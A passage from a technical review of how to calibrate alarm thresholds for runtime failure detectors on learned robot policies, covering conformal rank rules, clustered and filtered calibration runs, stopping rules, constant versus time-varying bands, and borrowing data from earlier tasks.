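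The simplest way to get the mix right is to list what will vary, such as object positions, object types and lighting, and draw each attempt's starting conditions at random. The user should not aim for a set number of successes from each condition. Suppose two layouts are equally common, and the policy succeeds 80 percent of the time on one and 20 percent on the other. In use, four out of five successes will come from the easy layout. If the user keeps retrying the hard layout until it has supplied as many successes as the easy one, and the hard layout produces higher scores, the threshold will probably be too high.

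### Successes that shouldn't count

Before calibrating, Agia and colleagues manually removed successful runs in which the policy had behaved unacceptably, for example by jittering. They also warn against keeping a run in which the policy closes the box but damages its lids, because the detector may then raise no alarm when the policy damages another box. Agia's doctoral thesis, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), includes this work and repeats the advice. Removing such runs matters more when calibrating on a handful of runs than on 50, because a single jittery success can set the threshold.

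After this filtering, the guarantee covers only acceptable successes, so the user should apply the same standard when counting false alarms. Agia and colleagues labelled their test runs only by whether the task was complete at the end. An alarm during a jittery but completed run would have counted as a false alarm, so their reported false-alarm rates may be slightly too high.

Whoever filters the rollouts should watch the videos without seeing the scores. Suppose a user has 20 successes and discards one because its peak score is far higher than the rest. At a 5 percent target, the rank rule then sets the threshold at the second-highest of the original 20 peaks, as the plain quantile without the "+1" does, and the average false-alarm rate is again 9.5 percent.

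### Why demonstrations are a poor substitute

The demonstrations that trained the policy already exist and are usually plentiful. Huang and colleagues had 100 demonstrations for each of their real surgical tasks, but only 19 calibration runs. Setting the threshold from the demonstrations would save a lot of robot time if it worked.

Agia and colleagues tried calibrating STAC on the demonstrations, and the false-alarm rate rose significantly. They blame a well-known problem with imitation learning, in which small errors lead the robot into situations that the demonstrations don't contain, where the policy's predictions are worse. The policy's successful runs therefore score higher than the demonstrations, and a threshold set from the demonstrations is too low. In two of the simulated tasks, the demonstrations came from a script that steered the arms through set waypoints, so they were probably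 also more regular than any of the policy's runs.

Huang and colleagues found a difference in the opposite direction. They compared peak scores from successful policy runs with those from demonstrations held back from the detector's training. Across all four tasks and both cameras, the policy's median peak was 2.2 to 8.4 percent lower than that of the demonstrations, and its interquartile range (the span of the middle half of the peaks) was 2.2 to 60.9 percent narrower. A threshold set from these demonstrations would probably have been too high, so the detector would have missed more failures. A plausible reason is that a human operator moves a little differently each time, while the policy tends to repeat a typical version of the movement. The comparison is rough, since it used only 25 held-back demonstrations for each simulated task and 10 for each real one, and medians are a poor guide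 to the few highest peaks that set a threshold.

The two results differ at least partly because the scores measure different things. STAC measures whether the policy is consistent with itself, which should be easiest on the recordings it learned from. The surgical detector measures whether the camera view changes as expected, and the demonstrations in the comparison were new to it. Someone with a different detector can't easily predict whether demonstrations would make the threshold too low or too high, so the safe choice is to calibrate on the policy's own runs. Demonstrations are still useful for training the detector, as Huang and colleagues used them, which leaves every successful rollout free for calibration.

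### Runs that share a layout or a session

Twenty runs from the same few starting layouts carry less information than 20 runs from different ones. Suppose one layout in five is awkward because the cup stands near the edge of the table. On awkward layouts, half of the successful runs peak above 0.60, and on the others none do. If the policy succeeds equally often on all layouts, 10 percent of successes peak above 0.60. If the highest of 20 calibration peaks falls below 0.60, the realized false-alarm rate will then be 10 percent or more.

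If every run uses a different random layout, the probability that none of the 20 runs peaks above 0.60 is 0.9²⁰, or 12 percent. With four layouts and five runs on each, the probability that a given layout produces no peak above 0.60 is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5⁵ = 0.806. The probability that all four produce none is 0.806⁴, or 42 percent. The last column of the table shows how many independent runs would carry the same risk.

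| How the 20 runs were collected | Chance that the false-alarm rate is 10% or more | Equivalent independent runs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 layouts, 1 run each | 12% | 20 |
| 10 layouts, 2 runs each | 20% | 15 |
| 4 layouts, 5 runs each | 42% | 8 |
| 1 layout, 20 runs | 80% | 2 |

The same thing happens when one operator collects all the runs in an afternoon. The operator places the objects in a habitual way, the light hardly changes, and which runs count depends on one person's idea of success.

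*Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) gives a version of the rank rule for grouped data. Its example is pupils in classrooms, where pupils from the same class tend to be more alike than pupils from different classes. Each of the K groups gets a weight of 1/(K+1), divided equally among its members, and the remaining 1/(K+1) goes to a score of infinity. The threshold is the lowest score at which the running total of the weights reaches 1−α. This limits the average error rate to α for a new observation from a new group.

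The threshold is finite only if K is at least 1/α − 1, which is the ordinary rule's condition with groups in place of runs. With 20 runs from four layouts, the lowest target the method supports is 20 percent. A 10 percent target takes nine layouts and a 5 percent target takes 19, however many runs there are on each. With one run per layout, the method reduces to the ordinary rule, so someone who can do only 20 runs should use a different layout for each. Changing the layout by moving a cup takes a few seconds.

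Only conditions that will vary in use need to vary during calibration. If the cup will always start on the same marked spot, 20 runs from that spot aren't clustered. If the same two operators will always run the robot, both should supply runs in proportion to how much each will use it. Calibration is harder when many operators will use the robot but only two are available now, because no calculation on two operators' runs can show how much the others will differ.

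Agia suggests that a smaller calibration set may be enough for a task with little variation, such as one in a single structured environment. A guarantee requires the same number of independent runs for any task, so the counts in the tables still apply. But when the scores of successful runs lie close together, a poorly placed threshold is less likely to miss failures.

### Keeping the calibration runs out of other decisions

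The user shouldn't train the detector on the calibration runs. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras et al., 2025) describes FIPER, a detector whose observation score comes from a small network trained on successful runs to copy the output of a second network with fixed random weights. A large copying error indicates an unfamiliar scene. The error is low on the network's training runs, so a threshold set from them tends to be too low.

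Römer, Kobras and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee strictly requires separate runs, but they used one set for both purposes because it worked well in their experiments. The set had 50 runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. FIPER raises an alarm only when its observation score and a score based on the policy's actions both cross their thresholds. With constant thresholds, it interrupted 13 percent of successful test runs on average, compared with 57 percent for a variant in which either score could raise the alarm alone. The target false alarm rate for each score ranged from 1 to 10 percent. Most of the test runs involved altered objects or starting positions, so these results can't show how much of the excess came from reusing the runs.

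Some detectors measure how far a new scene is from the calibration runs. Agia and colleagues scored each calibration run against only the others, because including the run itself would make its distance trivially low. This removes most of the bias, but the exact proof of the rank rule no longer applies.

Choosing the detector's settings on the calibration runs causes a similar problem. Suppose five candidate scores are independent and have the same distribution on successful runs. The user calibrates each on the same 19 successes at a 5 percent target, then keeps the one with the lowest threshold because it should catch the most failures. That threshold has an average false-alarm rate of 11.1 percent. Five smoothing windows applied to one score are closely related, so the bias would be smaller, but it would still raise the false-alarm rate. Changing α after seeing the peaks amounts to choosing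 the rank after seeing them, and needs the same correction.

The user can choose the score and the smoothing window using earlier tasks, or using a few extra successes on the new task that are kept out of calibration. Failed runs on the new task can help too, as long as the user doesn't compare them with the calibration successes until the settings are final.

### When to stop collecting

A user can keep running the robot until it has produced a planned number of successes. If the runs are independent, the peaks of the first 22 successes are 22 independent draws from the distribution of successful runs, however many failures came in between. Planning a number of attempts also works if the user computes the rank from the number of successes they actually get. Stopping at a set time is riskier because the run the user cuts off at the end of the day is more likely to be a long one, and long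 runs tend to have higher peaks.

The guarantee fails when the decision to stop collecting rollouts depends on the peaks. Suppose a user wants 90 percent confidence that the false alarm rate is at most 10 percent. After 22 successes the threshold is the highest peak, which seems too high to catch many failures. The user continues to 38 successes, where the exact rule allows the second-highest peak, and keeps the lower threshold. Each threshold has just under a 10 percent chance of giving a false alarm rate above the limit, but the chance that at least one of them does is 14.3 percent. Computing a third threshold at 52 successes raises that chance to 17.3 percent.

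The ordinary rule has the same problem. With a 10 percent target, setting one threshold from 9 successes and another from 19, then keeping the lower one, gives an average false-alarm rate of 12.4 percent.

A user who wants to set a threshold at more than one point during collection can divide δ among the planned looks. With δ = 0.10 split evenly between two looks, each threshold is allowed a 5 percent chance of missing the limit. The exact rule then lets the user set the threshold at the highest peak after 29 successes and at the second-highest after 46. The user can stop at 29 if that threshold is low enough to catch the failures seen so far, or continue to 46 and keep either threshold, since both meet the limit at least 90 percent of the time.

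This division is slightly wasteful because the two thresholds share runs and tend to be wrong together. The true chance that at least one misses the limit is 7.2 percent. An exact calculation for this plan allows looks at 26 and 42 successes, with a combined risk of 9.9 percent. Looking twice therefore requires only four more successes at either stopping point than planning a single look at 22 or 38.

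Some users will want to update the threshold after every run. The usual guarantees apply to one fixed calibration size, but *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) develops guarantees that hold as the calibration set grows. A guarantee that holds at every size generally requires more caution than one that holds at two planned sizes, so planning the updates in advance makes better use of a handful of runs. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) treats data that arrive in batches, each with its own calibration runs, and allows conditions to change between batches. Its guarantee limits the chance of even one error over all the batches, which is much stricter than necessary for a user who accepts one false alarm in ten successful runs.

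### Adding runs once the alarm can stop the robot

Once the detector is in use, any alarm stops the robot, so the log contains only the successes that stayed under the threshold. Collecting successes this way seems to take no extra work, but the highest-scoring ones are missing.

Suppose the threshold starts with a false-alarm rate of exactly 10 percent, and after a few hundred runs the user resets it to the 90th percentile of the logged successes' scores. The old threshold interrupted every run that scored above it, so the log contains only the lowest-scoring 90 percent of the runs that would have succeeded. The new threshold cuts off a tenth of those too, which raises the false-alarm rate to 10 + 0.1 × 90 = 19 percent. Repeating the process raises it to 27 percent, then 34, and after five recalibrations it reaches 47 percent.

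Keeping the original calibration runs slows the drift but doesn't stop it. Pooling 50 original runs, five of them above the threshold, with 200 logged successes gives a new threshold with a false-alarm rate of about 17 percent. The log doesn't show the increase, because every success in it finished without an alarm. The detector will even seem to be improving, since the lower threshold catches more failures.

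Methods that adjust the threshold after each run drift in the same way. Quantile tracking, for example, raises the threshold after each false alarm and lowers it by a smaller amount after each success without an alarm. With α = 0.10 and a step size of 0.01, these changes are 0.009 up and 0.001 down. If the alarm stops every run that triggers it, nobody records a false alarm, so the threshold can only fall. After 100 successes without an alarm, a threshold of 0.62 would fall to 0.52.

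Letting a random share of runs continue after an alarm, with a person watching, avoids the bias. Before each run, a computer makes it a logging run with probability one in four. During a logging run, the detector records alarms and calls the person over but doesn't stop the robot. All the successes from logging runs, with or without an alarm, form a fair sample, so the ordinary rules apply to them. Letting the operator choose the logging runs would bias the sample, because people would naturally let the promising ones continue.

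For example, suppose 300 runs would include 200 successes and 100 failures if nothing stopped them, and the detector raises an alarm on 20 of the successes and 80 of the failures. Logging one run in four yields about 50 successes, including 5 that set off an alarm. The person has to supervise about 25 runs after an alarm, and about 20 of these will fail. This is acceptable when a failure means a dropped cup, but not when it means torn tissue.

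The user could also keep all 180 quiet successes and count each of the five that raised an alarm four times. This uses more of the data, but the estimate of how many successes lie above the threshold still depends on the same five runs, and the exact guarantee no longer applies. Quantile tracking similarly needs a step four times as large for each false alarm in a logging run. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) extends quantile tracking to feedback that arrives only with some probability at each step, and gives a guarantee for the long-run error rate.

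A closely related problem is semi-bandit feedback, in which an algorithm predicts a set of possible answers and sees the correct one only if it is in the set. *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback* (2024) assumes the data come from a fixed distribution, while *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) allows an adversary to choose them. In both, the algorithm learns when the correct answer was outside its set. A robot alarm gives less information, because stopping the run hides whether it would have failed. A person could inspect the scene after each alarm and guess whether the run would have succeeded, but any wrong guesses would enter the calibration data.

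If runs can't safely continue after an alarm, the user should keep the threshold fixed during normal use and recalibrate it only from separate, supervised sessions in which alarms don't stop the robot.

### Changes that mean starting again

Even a carefully collected calibration set applies only to the version of the system it was collected on. The table lists common changes to the system and what each means for the runs already collected.

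| Change | What to do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained or fine-tuned policy | Collect new runs | The policy moves differently, and its internal features change |
| Moved or replaced camera | Collect new runs | The policy and often the detector receive different images |
| New gripper, arm or control rate | Collect new runs | The same commands produce different motion |
| Different number of actions between plans | Collect new runs | The robot reacts at different moments, and scores that add up over decisions change scale |
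| Longer time limit | Collect new runs | Slow attempts that used to fail now count as successes |
| Retrained detector or new smoothing window | Rescore the recorded runs | The robot's behaviour is unchanged |

The number of actions between plans matters. STAC, for example, adds one term for each pair of successive decisions, so a policy that replans every four steps instead of every eight produces about twice as many terms in a run of the same length.

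Rescoring takes no robot time, but it requires a full recording of the detector's inputs, such as camera images, actions and internal features, not just the peak scores. Those runs also must not have been used to train the new detector or choose its settings.

Simulations by Xu and colleagues showed that moving the camera doesn't always invalidate a threshold. If the camera has moved only slightly, a user who lacks the time to recalibrate can first test the old threshold on a few successful runs. After retraining the policy, it is better to recalibrate straight away, even if the success rate has gone up, because a better policy can still have higher failure scores.

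Gripper pads wear down and lenses get dirty gradually, so the user can record the date of every calibration run and repeat a short logging session at fixed intervals. Choosing the intervals in advance keeps the timing of the next session from depending on a bad week of alarms.

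## Constant and time-varying thresholds from a small sample

A constant threshold set from twenty successful runs uses only the highest score in each run, regardless of when it occurred. Many detectors give higher scores in some phases of a task even when nothing is wrong, for example while the gripper closes on an object. A threshold that varies over time can be high in those phases and low elsewhere, so it may catch failures that a constant threshold misses. But the same few runs must then determine a whole curve instead of one number.

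Published detectors build time-varying thresholds in two ways. Some use a functional conformal band, which is a mean curve plus a time-varying width scaled by a single conformal quantile. Others take a separate quantile of the calibration scores at each time step, which is simpler but gives no guarantee for the run as a whole.

### Building a band

Jacopo Diquigiovanni, Matteo Fontana and Simone Vantini developed functional bands for data in which each observation is a whole curve, and Xu and colleagues applied them to failure scores. The construction has six steps:

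1. Split the calibration runs at random into a shape group and a width group.
2. Average the score curves of the shape group to get a mean curve μ(t).
3. From the same group, compute a width curve m(t) that measures how much successful runs normally vary at each time.
4. For each run j in the width group, find its largest rise above the mean, measured in units of the width: Dⱼ = max over t of (sⱼ(t) − μ(t)) / m(t), where sⱼ(t) is the run's score at time t.
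5. Sort the N values of D from the width group and take the one at rank ⌈(N+1)(1−α)⌉. Call it h.
6. Set the threshold at time t to μ(t) + h·m(t).

A new successful run triggers an alarm exactly when its own D exceeds h. The band is therefore a constant threshold on a rescaled score, so the rank rule's proof and the Beta law still apply, with N in place of n. The two groups must not overlap, because runs in the shape group help set the mean and width, which makes their own values of D too small.

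Xu and colleagues use one of two width curves. The simpler one is constant, so the band stays at the same height above the mean throughout. The other is, at each time, the largest distance between the mean and any curve in the shape group, after leaving out the runs that strayed furthest overall. At α = 0.05, this trimming drops no runs until the shape group has at least 19, so in a smaller group a single odd run can widen the band.

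Anyone copying the formulas should check step 4, where Xu and colleagues' appendix subtracts the score from the mean, which measures dips instead of rises. This is probably a misprint, because two later papers on failure detectors, *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) and *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026), subtract the mean from the score. Römer, Kobras and colleagues use the absolute distance for their FIPER detector, which is valid but a little cautious, since a run with unusually low scores also raises the threshold.

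### What a band can gain and lose

Suppose successful runs score about 0.60 while the robot grasps a cup and about 0.20 while it carries the cup, with widths of 0.10 and 0.05. The highest score in the calibration runs is 0.70, during a grasp, so the constant threshold is 0.70. The largest D is 1.5, from a run that reached 0.275 during the carry, so the band's threshold is 0.75 during the grasp and 0.275 during the carry. If the robot drops the cup while carrying it and the score jumps to 0.50, only the band raises an alarm, but the band misses a bad grasp that peaks at 0.72, which the constant threshold catches.

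Now suppose one run in the width group grasps the cup three seconds late, so it scores 0.60 while the other runs are already carrying. Its D is (0.60 − 0.20)/0.05 = 8. If h is the highest value of D, the threshold rises to 0.60 during the carry and 1.40 during the grasp. The dropped cup no longer sets off the alarm, and if scores can't exceed 1, neither will any failed grasp. The late run hardly changes a constant threshold, because it still peaks at 0.60.

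Setting a minimum for the width curve limits this kind of damage. With a minimum of 0.10, the late run's D falls to 4 and the threshold during the grasp falls to 1.00. The minimum has to come from the shape group or earlier experience, because the width group should set only h.

### What the split costs

Liu, Qing and colleagues put 30 percent of their calibration runs in the shape group and 70 percent in the width group, a split they attribute to the code released with *SAFE*. Park and colleagues use the same split. With 20 successful runs, this leaves 14 to set h. The rank ⌈15(1−α)⌉ is at most 14 only if α is at least 1/15, or 6.7 percent, so a 5 percent target gives no finite band. A constant threshold from all 20 runs can meet that target.

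The table compares constant and time-varying thresholds at four sample sizes. The certified limits assume that the constant threshold is set at the highest peak, and the time-varying band at the highest D.

| Successful runs | Lowest target, constant | Lowest target, band | Limit at 90% confidence, constant | Limit at 90% confidence, band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 12.5% | 20.6% | 28.0% |
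| 20 | 4.8% | 6.7% | 10.9% | 15.2% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 6.4% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 1.4% | 2.3% | 3.2% |

Meeting a 5 percent target on average takes 27 runs with a time-varying band and 19 with a constant threshold. Being 90 percent confident of meeting a 10 percent limit takes 31 runs with the band and 22 with the constant threshold.

Xu and colleagues, Park and colleagues, and Liu, Qing and colleagues all define h as a plain quantile, without the "+1". A plain quantile always returns a number, so a user may not notice that the band is invalid. For 14 values and α = 0.05, some conventions return the highest value of D, which gives an average false-alarm rate of 6.7 percent. NumPy's default returns a point about a third of the way from the second-highest value to the highest, which gives an average rate between 6.7 and 13.3 percent.

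Some published results rely on small calibration sets. Liu, Qing and colleagues had 20 calibration successes on two of their three real tasks and used targets from 5 to 25 percent. They acknowledge that their band has no finite-sample guarantee. For the crumpled towel, Xu and colleagues used 4 runs for the mean and 13 for the width, so even the highest value of D gives an average false-alarm rate of 7.1 percent, above the 5 percent target. Five of their eight real-robot calibrations had fewer than the 19 width runs needed for a 5 percent target.

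In their appendix, Römer, Kobras and colleagues use the "+1" for the constant threshold but not for the band. They calibrated on ten runs per real task at targets from 1 to 10 percent. Even at 10 percent, the loosest target, a valid band would need nine of the ten runs to set its width, leaving one for the mean curve.

### Taking the shape from other data

The false-alarm guarantee requires only that the mean and width curves don't depend on the runs that set h. If the curves come from demonstrations, simulation or an earlier task, all 20 successful runs can set h. Badly chosen curves make the detector miss more failures but don't affect the guarantee.

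Demonstrations are a poor source for a threshold's height, but they can supply its shape, since h corrects the overall level. The shape should come from demonstrations held out of the detector's training, because the detector may give almost flat curves on data it has already seen. A mean curve from an earlier task is useful only if the two tasks have similar phases at similar times. If the grasp came at second 5 in the old task but comes at second 12 in the new one, the threshold will be high at the wrong time, and a constant threshold would be better.

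### Separate quantiles at each time step

The per-step method sets the threshold at each time step to the 1−α quantile of the calibration scores at that step. At any given step, about a fraction α of successful runs score above the threshold. But a successful run counts as a false alarm if it crosses the threshold even once, so the false-alarm rate over whole runs can exceed α, especially when runs are long.

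Suppose a task has ten phases whose scores are independent of each other, and the threshold in each phase is the highest of 20 calibration scores. A new successful run exceeds the threshold in a given phase with probability 1/21, or 4.8 percent, and in at least one phase with probability 1 − (20/21)¹⁰, or 39 percent. With 30 phases, the probability of exceeding at least one threshold rises to 77 percent. The thresholds can't be moved to a higher rank because each is already the highest score in its phase.

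The user could divide the target among the phases, but dividing 10 percent among 30 phases allows only 0.33 percent for each, which takes 299 successful runs. A band needs only nine runs in its width group for the same target, because step 4 reduces each run's curve to one number before taking the quantile. Scores at neighbouring time steps are usually closely related, so a 300-step run has far fewer than 300 independent chances of a false alarm. But the user doesn't know how many, and so can't predict the false alarm rate.

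Römer, Kobras and colleagues make the same distinction for FIPER. Their Proposition 1 bounds the chance that FIPER interrupts a new successful run at any point. It covers constant thresholds and bands, but they note that it doesn't cover per-step thresholds. Their appendix also gives a per-step threshold equal to the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, with the multiple taken from the normal distribution. This gives a finite threshold from any two runs at any target, but only because it assumes the scores are normally distributed.

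The comparison covered all three threshold types on three simulated and two real tasks, averaging over targets from 1 to 10 percent. FIPER raises an alarm only when both of its scores cross their thresholds. The last column is for the variant that raises an alarm when either score crosses its threshold.

| Threshold | Failures caught | Successes interrupted | Time of alarm, as share of the time limit | Successes interrupted, either score |
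|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 59% | 13% | 45% | 57% |
| Band | 72% | 16% | 47% | 82% |
| Per-step | 91% | 35% | 30% | 95% |

The targets average 5.5 percent, so all three interrupted more successes than intended. This doesn't contradict Proposition 1 for the constant threshold and the band, because the proposition covers only runs like the calibration runs, and most of the test runs were different. The per-step threshold exceeded its target by much more.

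Römer, Kobras and colleagues nevertheless chose the per-step threshold for FIPER because it scored best on a measure that rewards early alarms. They argue that conformal thresholds are too cautious to predict failures before they happen, and that in surgery or work alongside people, an early warning may be worth extra false alarms. That is a fair reason to accept more false alarms, but not to use per-step quantiles, because a band with a 30 percent target would also raise alarms earlier, and the user would know roughly how many good runs it would interrupt.

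Liu, Qing and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested their visual failure detector on ten simulated LIBERO tasks with 50 successful calibration runs. With OpenVLA, per-step thresholds raised alarms after 15 percent of the run on average, compared with 45 percent for bands, but their balanced accuracy was lower, at 62 percent against 74 percent. With π0, balanced accuracy was 79 percent for per-step thresholds and 84 percent for bands.

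### Runs of different lengths

*VLA-FAIL* uses a constant threshold because episodes vary in length. A time-varying threshold requires matching moments across runs, which is hard when one run takes 20 seconds and another takes 35.

The simplest choice is to align runs by elapsed time. Park and colleagues extend short runs to a common length by repeating their final score, so after second 20 the mean curve includes runs that have already finished. A slow run still grasping at second 25 is therefore compared with a threshold based partly on finished runs.

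Liu, Qing and colleagues also tried putting each run on a common scale from 0 to 100 percent complete. For bands, this raised balanced accuracy from 65 to 74 percent with OpenVLA, but only from 83 to 84 percent with π0. The length of a live run isn't known in advance, so they assume it will match the average successful calibration run. If that average is 40 seconds and the live run will take 60, at second 30 the run is half finished, but the detector uses the threshold for 75 percent.

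Each calibration run is stretched according to its own true length, while the live run is stretched according to an assumed one. The live run is then no longer interchangeable with the calibration runs, and even the "+1" doesn't restore the guarantee. A user can avoid this by choosing the assumed length from the shape group and using it to compute D for the width group, exactly as the detector will do live. Slow runs will then have large values of D because of their irregular timing, and this will raise the band.

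### Direct comparisons with few runs

The comparison closest to few-shot recalibration comes from the surgical robot, where Huang and colleagues tested time-varying bands against constant thresholds set from 19 successful runs per task. With the wrist camera, the bands caught 87.5 percent of failures and the constant thresholds caught 95.6 percent, so the bands missed 26 more failures. The bands interrupted none of the 80 successful test runs, while the constant thresholds interrupted two, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

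The error went the other way for another score, based on the entropy (roughly, the spread) of the policy's proposed actions. False alarms rose from 0 percent with constant thresholds to 17.5 percent with bands, or 14 of the 80 successful runs, compared with about four for a 5 percent target. So on the same robot, one set of bands seems to have been too high and another too low. Such errors are to be expected from curves built on a handful of runs, though bad luck in the width group could also have contributed.

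Time-varying bands did better in a comparison with far more data. Xu and colleagues replaced the constant threshold on STAC, Agia and colleagues' action-consistency score, with a band on four simulated tasks, each with and without a camera bump. They calibrated on about 100 to 1,000 successful runs per task. Alarms came earlier in all eight settings. In the task of putting a square on a peg, the average alarm moved from step 352 to step 119, while a successful run took 151 steps on average. Their accuracy measure, which weights successes and failures unequally, improved in five settings and got worse in three.

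Much of this gain probably comes from the type of score. STAC adds up its values over the run, so a constant threshold has to be as high as the final totals of successful runs, and a failing run crosses it late. A band rises with the total. Someone with few runs can avoid the problem more easily by keeping a constant threshold and adding up only the most recent steps, as FIPER does. In Römer, Kobras and colleagues' tests, adding up the whole run was sometimes more accurate than adding up recent steps, but it led to much later alarms and worked mainly because failed runs last longer.

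FIPER's results also show that bands are more sensitive to changed conditions. When either score could raise the alarm, bands interrupted 82 percent of successful runs, compared with 57 percent for constant thresholds. Römer, Kobras and colleagues attribute such false alarms to runs in which the policy does subtasks in a different order or at an irregular pace. But when both scores were required, the band looked better, catching 13 percentage points more failures than the constant threshold with 3 points more false alarms.

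Park and colleagues favor time-varying bands, arguing that a fixed threshold ignores how scores naturally change during a run. In their examples, the band is lower at the start, when successful runs are alike, and higher in the middle, when they differ more. However, their detector's scores stay low throughout successful runs, and a band can add less when the curves are flatter. Liu, Qing and colleagues conclude that no single way of setting the threshold suits every detector, and they choose a method for each detector using separate validation runs.

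### Which to use

With about 10 successful runs, a constant threshold is the sensible choice because it can meet a 10 percent false-alarm target. A time-varying band can meet that target only if nine of the ten runs are used to set its width. If the score climbs steadily even in good runs, the user can sum it over a short window or subtract the mean curve of held-back demonstrations, then apply the rank rule to the result.

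With about 20 runs, a constant threshold is still the better default. At a 10 percent false-alarm target, it equals the second-highest peak score, so one odd run can't set it, whereas a band that uses 30 percent of the runs for its shape and the rest to set h depends on the highest of 14 values. A band is worth considering if its shape comes from other data, the detector's scores clearly follow the phases of the task, and the policy works at a steady pace. All 20 runs can then be used to set h, which becomes the second-highest of 20 values, the same rank as the constant threshold.

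With about 50 rollouts, the choice between a constant threshold and a time-varying band depends on the target false-alarm rate. At 10 percent, a band is reasonable if the scores have a clear pattern over time. If 15 runs set its shape and 35 set its width, the width comes from the third-highest value of D, so the band can tolerate two runs with unusual timing. At 5 percent, the width comes from the highest of the 35 values, so a single late grasp can make the band too wide, whereas a constant threshold uses the second-highest of 50 peak scores.

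With about 100 rollouts, splitting them does little harm. The band uses the third-highest of 70 values at a 5 percent false-alarm target and the seventh-highest at 10 percent. The choice between a constant threshold and a time-varying band then depends mainly on the score. A user can make that choice by checking which type catches more failures on earlier tasks at the same false-alarm rate, but has to do so before anyone looks at the new calibration rollouts.

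Per-step quantiles don't become safe at any of these sizes, because more runs make the false-alarm rate at each step more accurate but leave the rate for the whole run unknown. Per-step quantiles can still set a band's shape. The user computes the per-step curve from the shape group, finds each remaining run's largest ratio of score to curve, and multiplies the curve by the ratio at the conformal rank. If the score is always positive, this keeps the low thresholds in quiet phases and has the same guarantee as any other band.

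## Using data from earlier tasks to need fewer new rollouts

With five successful runs on a new task, a distribution-free threshold can't guarantee a false alarm rate below 1/6. Even a threshold at the highest peak score from those runs interrupts 16.7 percent of good runs on average. Reaching 5 percent with five runs requires assumptions about how the scores are distributed, data from earlier tasks, or both.

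Robot studies mostly calibrate the threshold on runs from either earlier tasks or the new task. *SAFE* uses only earlier tasks, while Römer and colleagues set each task's threshold from its own runs. No robot study seems to have combined a few new runs with data from earlier tasks, so most of the evidence for this approach comes from image recognition, chemistry, radio signals and census data.

### Borrowing the spread

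Suppose typical peak scores differ between tasks, but peaks vary by about the same amount within each task. The user can then estimate the centre from the five new runs and take the spread and tail shape from earlier tasks. The threshold is M + cσ, where M is the mean of the five new peaks, σ is the standard deviation of peaks within earlier tasks, and c depends on the tail shape.

If the peaks follow a normal distribution and σ is known, 5 percent of good runs peak more than 1.645σ above the true mean. But a threshold of M + 1.645σ interrupts 6.7 percent of good runs on average, because M has a standard error of σ/√5, or 0.447σ. This error raises the variance of the gap between a new peak and M to σ²(1 + 1/5). If M is one standard error too low, the threshold interrupts 11.6 percent of good runs.

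Multiplying the margin by √(1 + 1/5) = 1.095 brings the average false-alarm rate back to exactly 5 percent and makes the threshold M + 1.80σ. In 16 percent of calibration sets, however, M is at least one standard error too low, and the threshold then interrupts at least 8.8 percent of successful rollouts. A user who wants 90 percent confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 5 percent needs a threshold of M + 2.22σ, which interrupts 2.1 percent of successful rollouts on average. Without the normal assumption, the same confidence requires 45 successful rollouts.

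The first five of the nine invented peaks given at the start are 0.31, 0.22, 0.47, 0.28 and 0.39, with a mean of 0.334. If earlier tasks give σ = 0.10, the corrected threshold is 0.51.

This method fails when scores on the new task have a different spread than scores on the earlier tasks. If scores are normal and the true spread is 1.5σ instead of σ, a corrected threshold meant to interrupt 5 percent of good runs interrupts 13.6 percent. If the true spread is 0.5σ, the threshold interrupts about one good run in 2,000, but it is so high that the detector may miss most failures. More data from the earlier tasks doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong spread. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* describes such a change as a map that moves every realized false-alarm rate. For a spread of 1.5σ, the map also moves a rate of 10 percent to 19.6 percent.

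The user can avoid borrowing σ by estimating the spread from the five runs. If s is their standard deviation, an average false alarm rate of 5 percent requires a threshold of M + 2.34s, and s is a very rough estimate. *Foresight* (2026), a robot failure detector, uses a threshold of this general form, a mean curve plus a multiple of a spread curve, but it takes the mean and the multiple from the same successful runs. With five runs, this would set the threshold too low if the spread curve is their ordinary standard deviation, because no run can lie more than 1.79 standard deviations above the mean of a group of five that includes it. The multiple therefore can't reach the 2.34 that normally distributed scores require, even for a single time step.

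### Treating tasks as draws from a population

A user who doesn't want to assume a shape can instead assume that the new task comes from the same population as the earlier ones. The tasks are then exchangeable, as individual runs are in the rank rule.

The simplest method needs no new runs. Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, draw one observation at random from each group and calibrate on those. For an alarm threshold, this means taking one peak from each of K earlier tasks and applying the rank rule to the K peaks. The weighted rule of Lee and colleagues, with tasks in place of layouts, uses every run. Both methods need at least nine tasks for a 10 percent target and 19 for a 5 percent target.

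Dunn and colleagues also repeat the random draw many times and average the results, which makes the answer more stable. They can prove only that the error rate stays below 2α, but in practice it is close to α. A simple average of the groups' score distributions also works well, but its guarantee holds only as the number of groups approaches infinity.

These methods ignore the five new runs. Fisch, Schuster and colleagues (2021), in *Few-shot Conformal Prediction with Auxiliary Tasks*, use them to predict a threshold and then correct the prediction on earlier tasks. Applied to peak scores, the method has three steps:

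1. Choose a formula that turns five peaks into a provisional threshold. Fisch and colleagues train a small neural network for this on some of the earlier tasks, but M + 1.645σ would also do.
2. On each of K other earlier tasks, apply the formula to five runs and record the share Fᵢ(Qᵢ + λ) of the task's good runs that peak at or below the provisional threshold Qᵢ plus a constant λ.
3. Find the smallest λ for which the sum of these shares, divided by K+1, is at least 1−α, and add it to the new task's provisional threshold.

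Dividing by K+1 treats the new task as if all its runs set off the alarm. The average false-alarm rate on the K earlier tasks must therefore be at most α − (1−α)/K. For a 10 percent target, this limit is zero with 9 tasks, 5.5 percent with 20 and 8.2 percent with 50, so with few earlier tasks the corrected threshold has to be very high.

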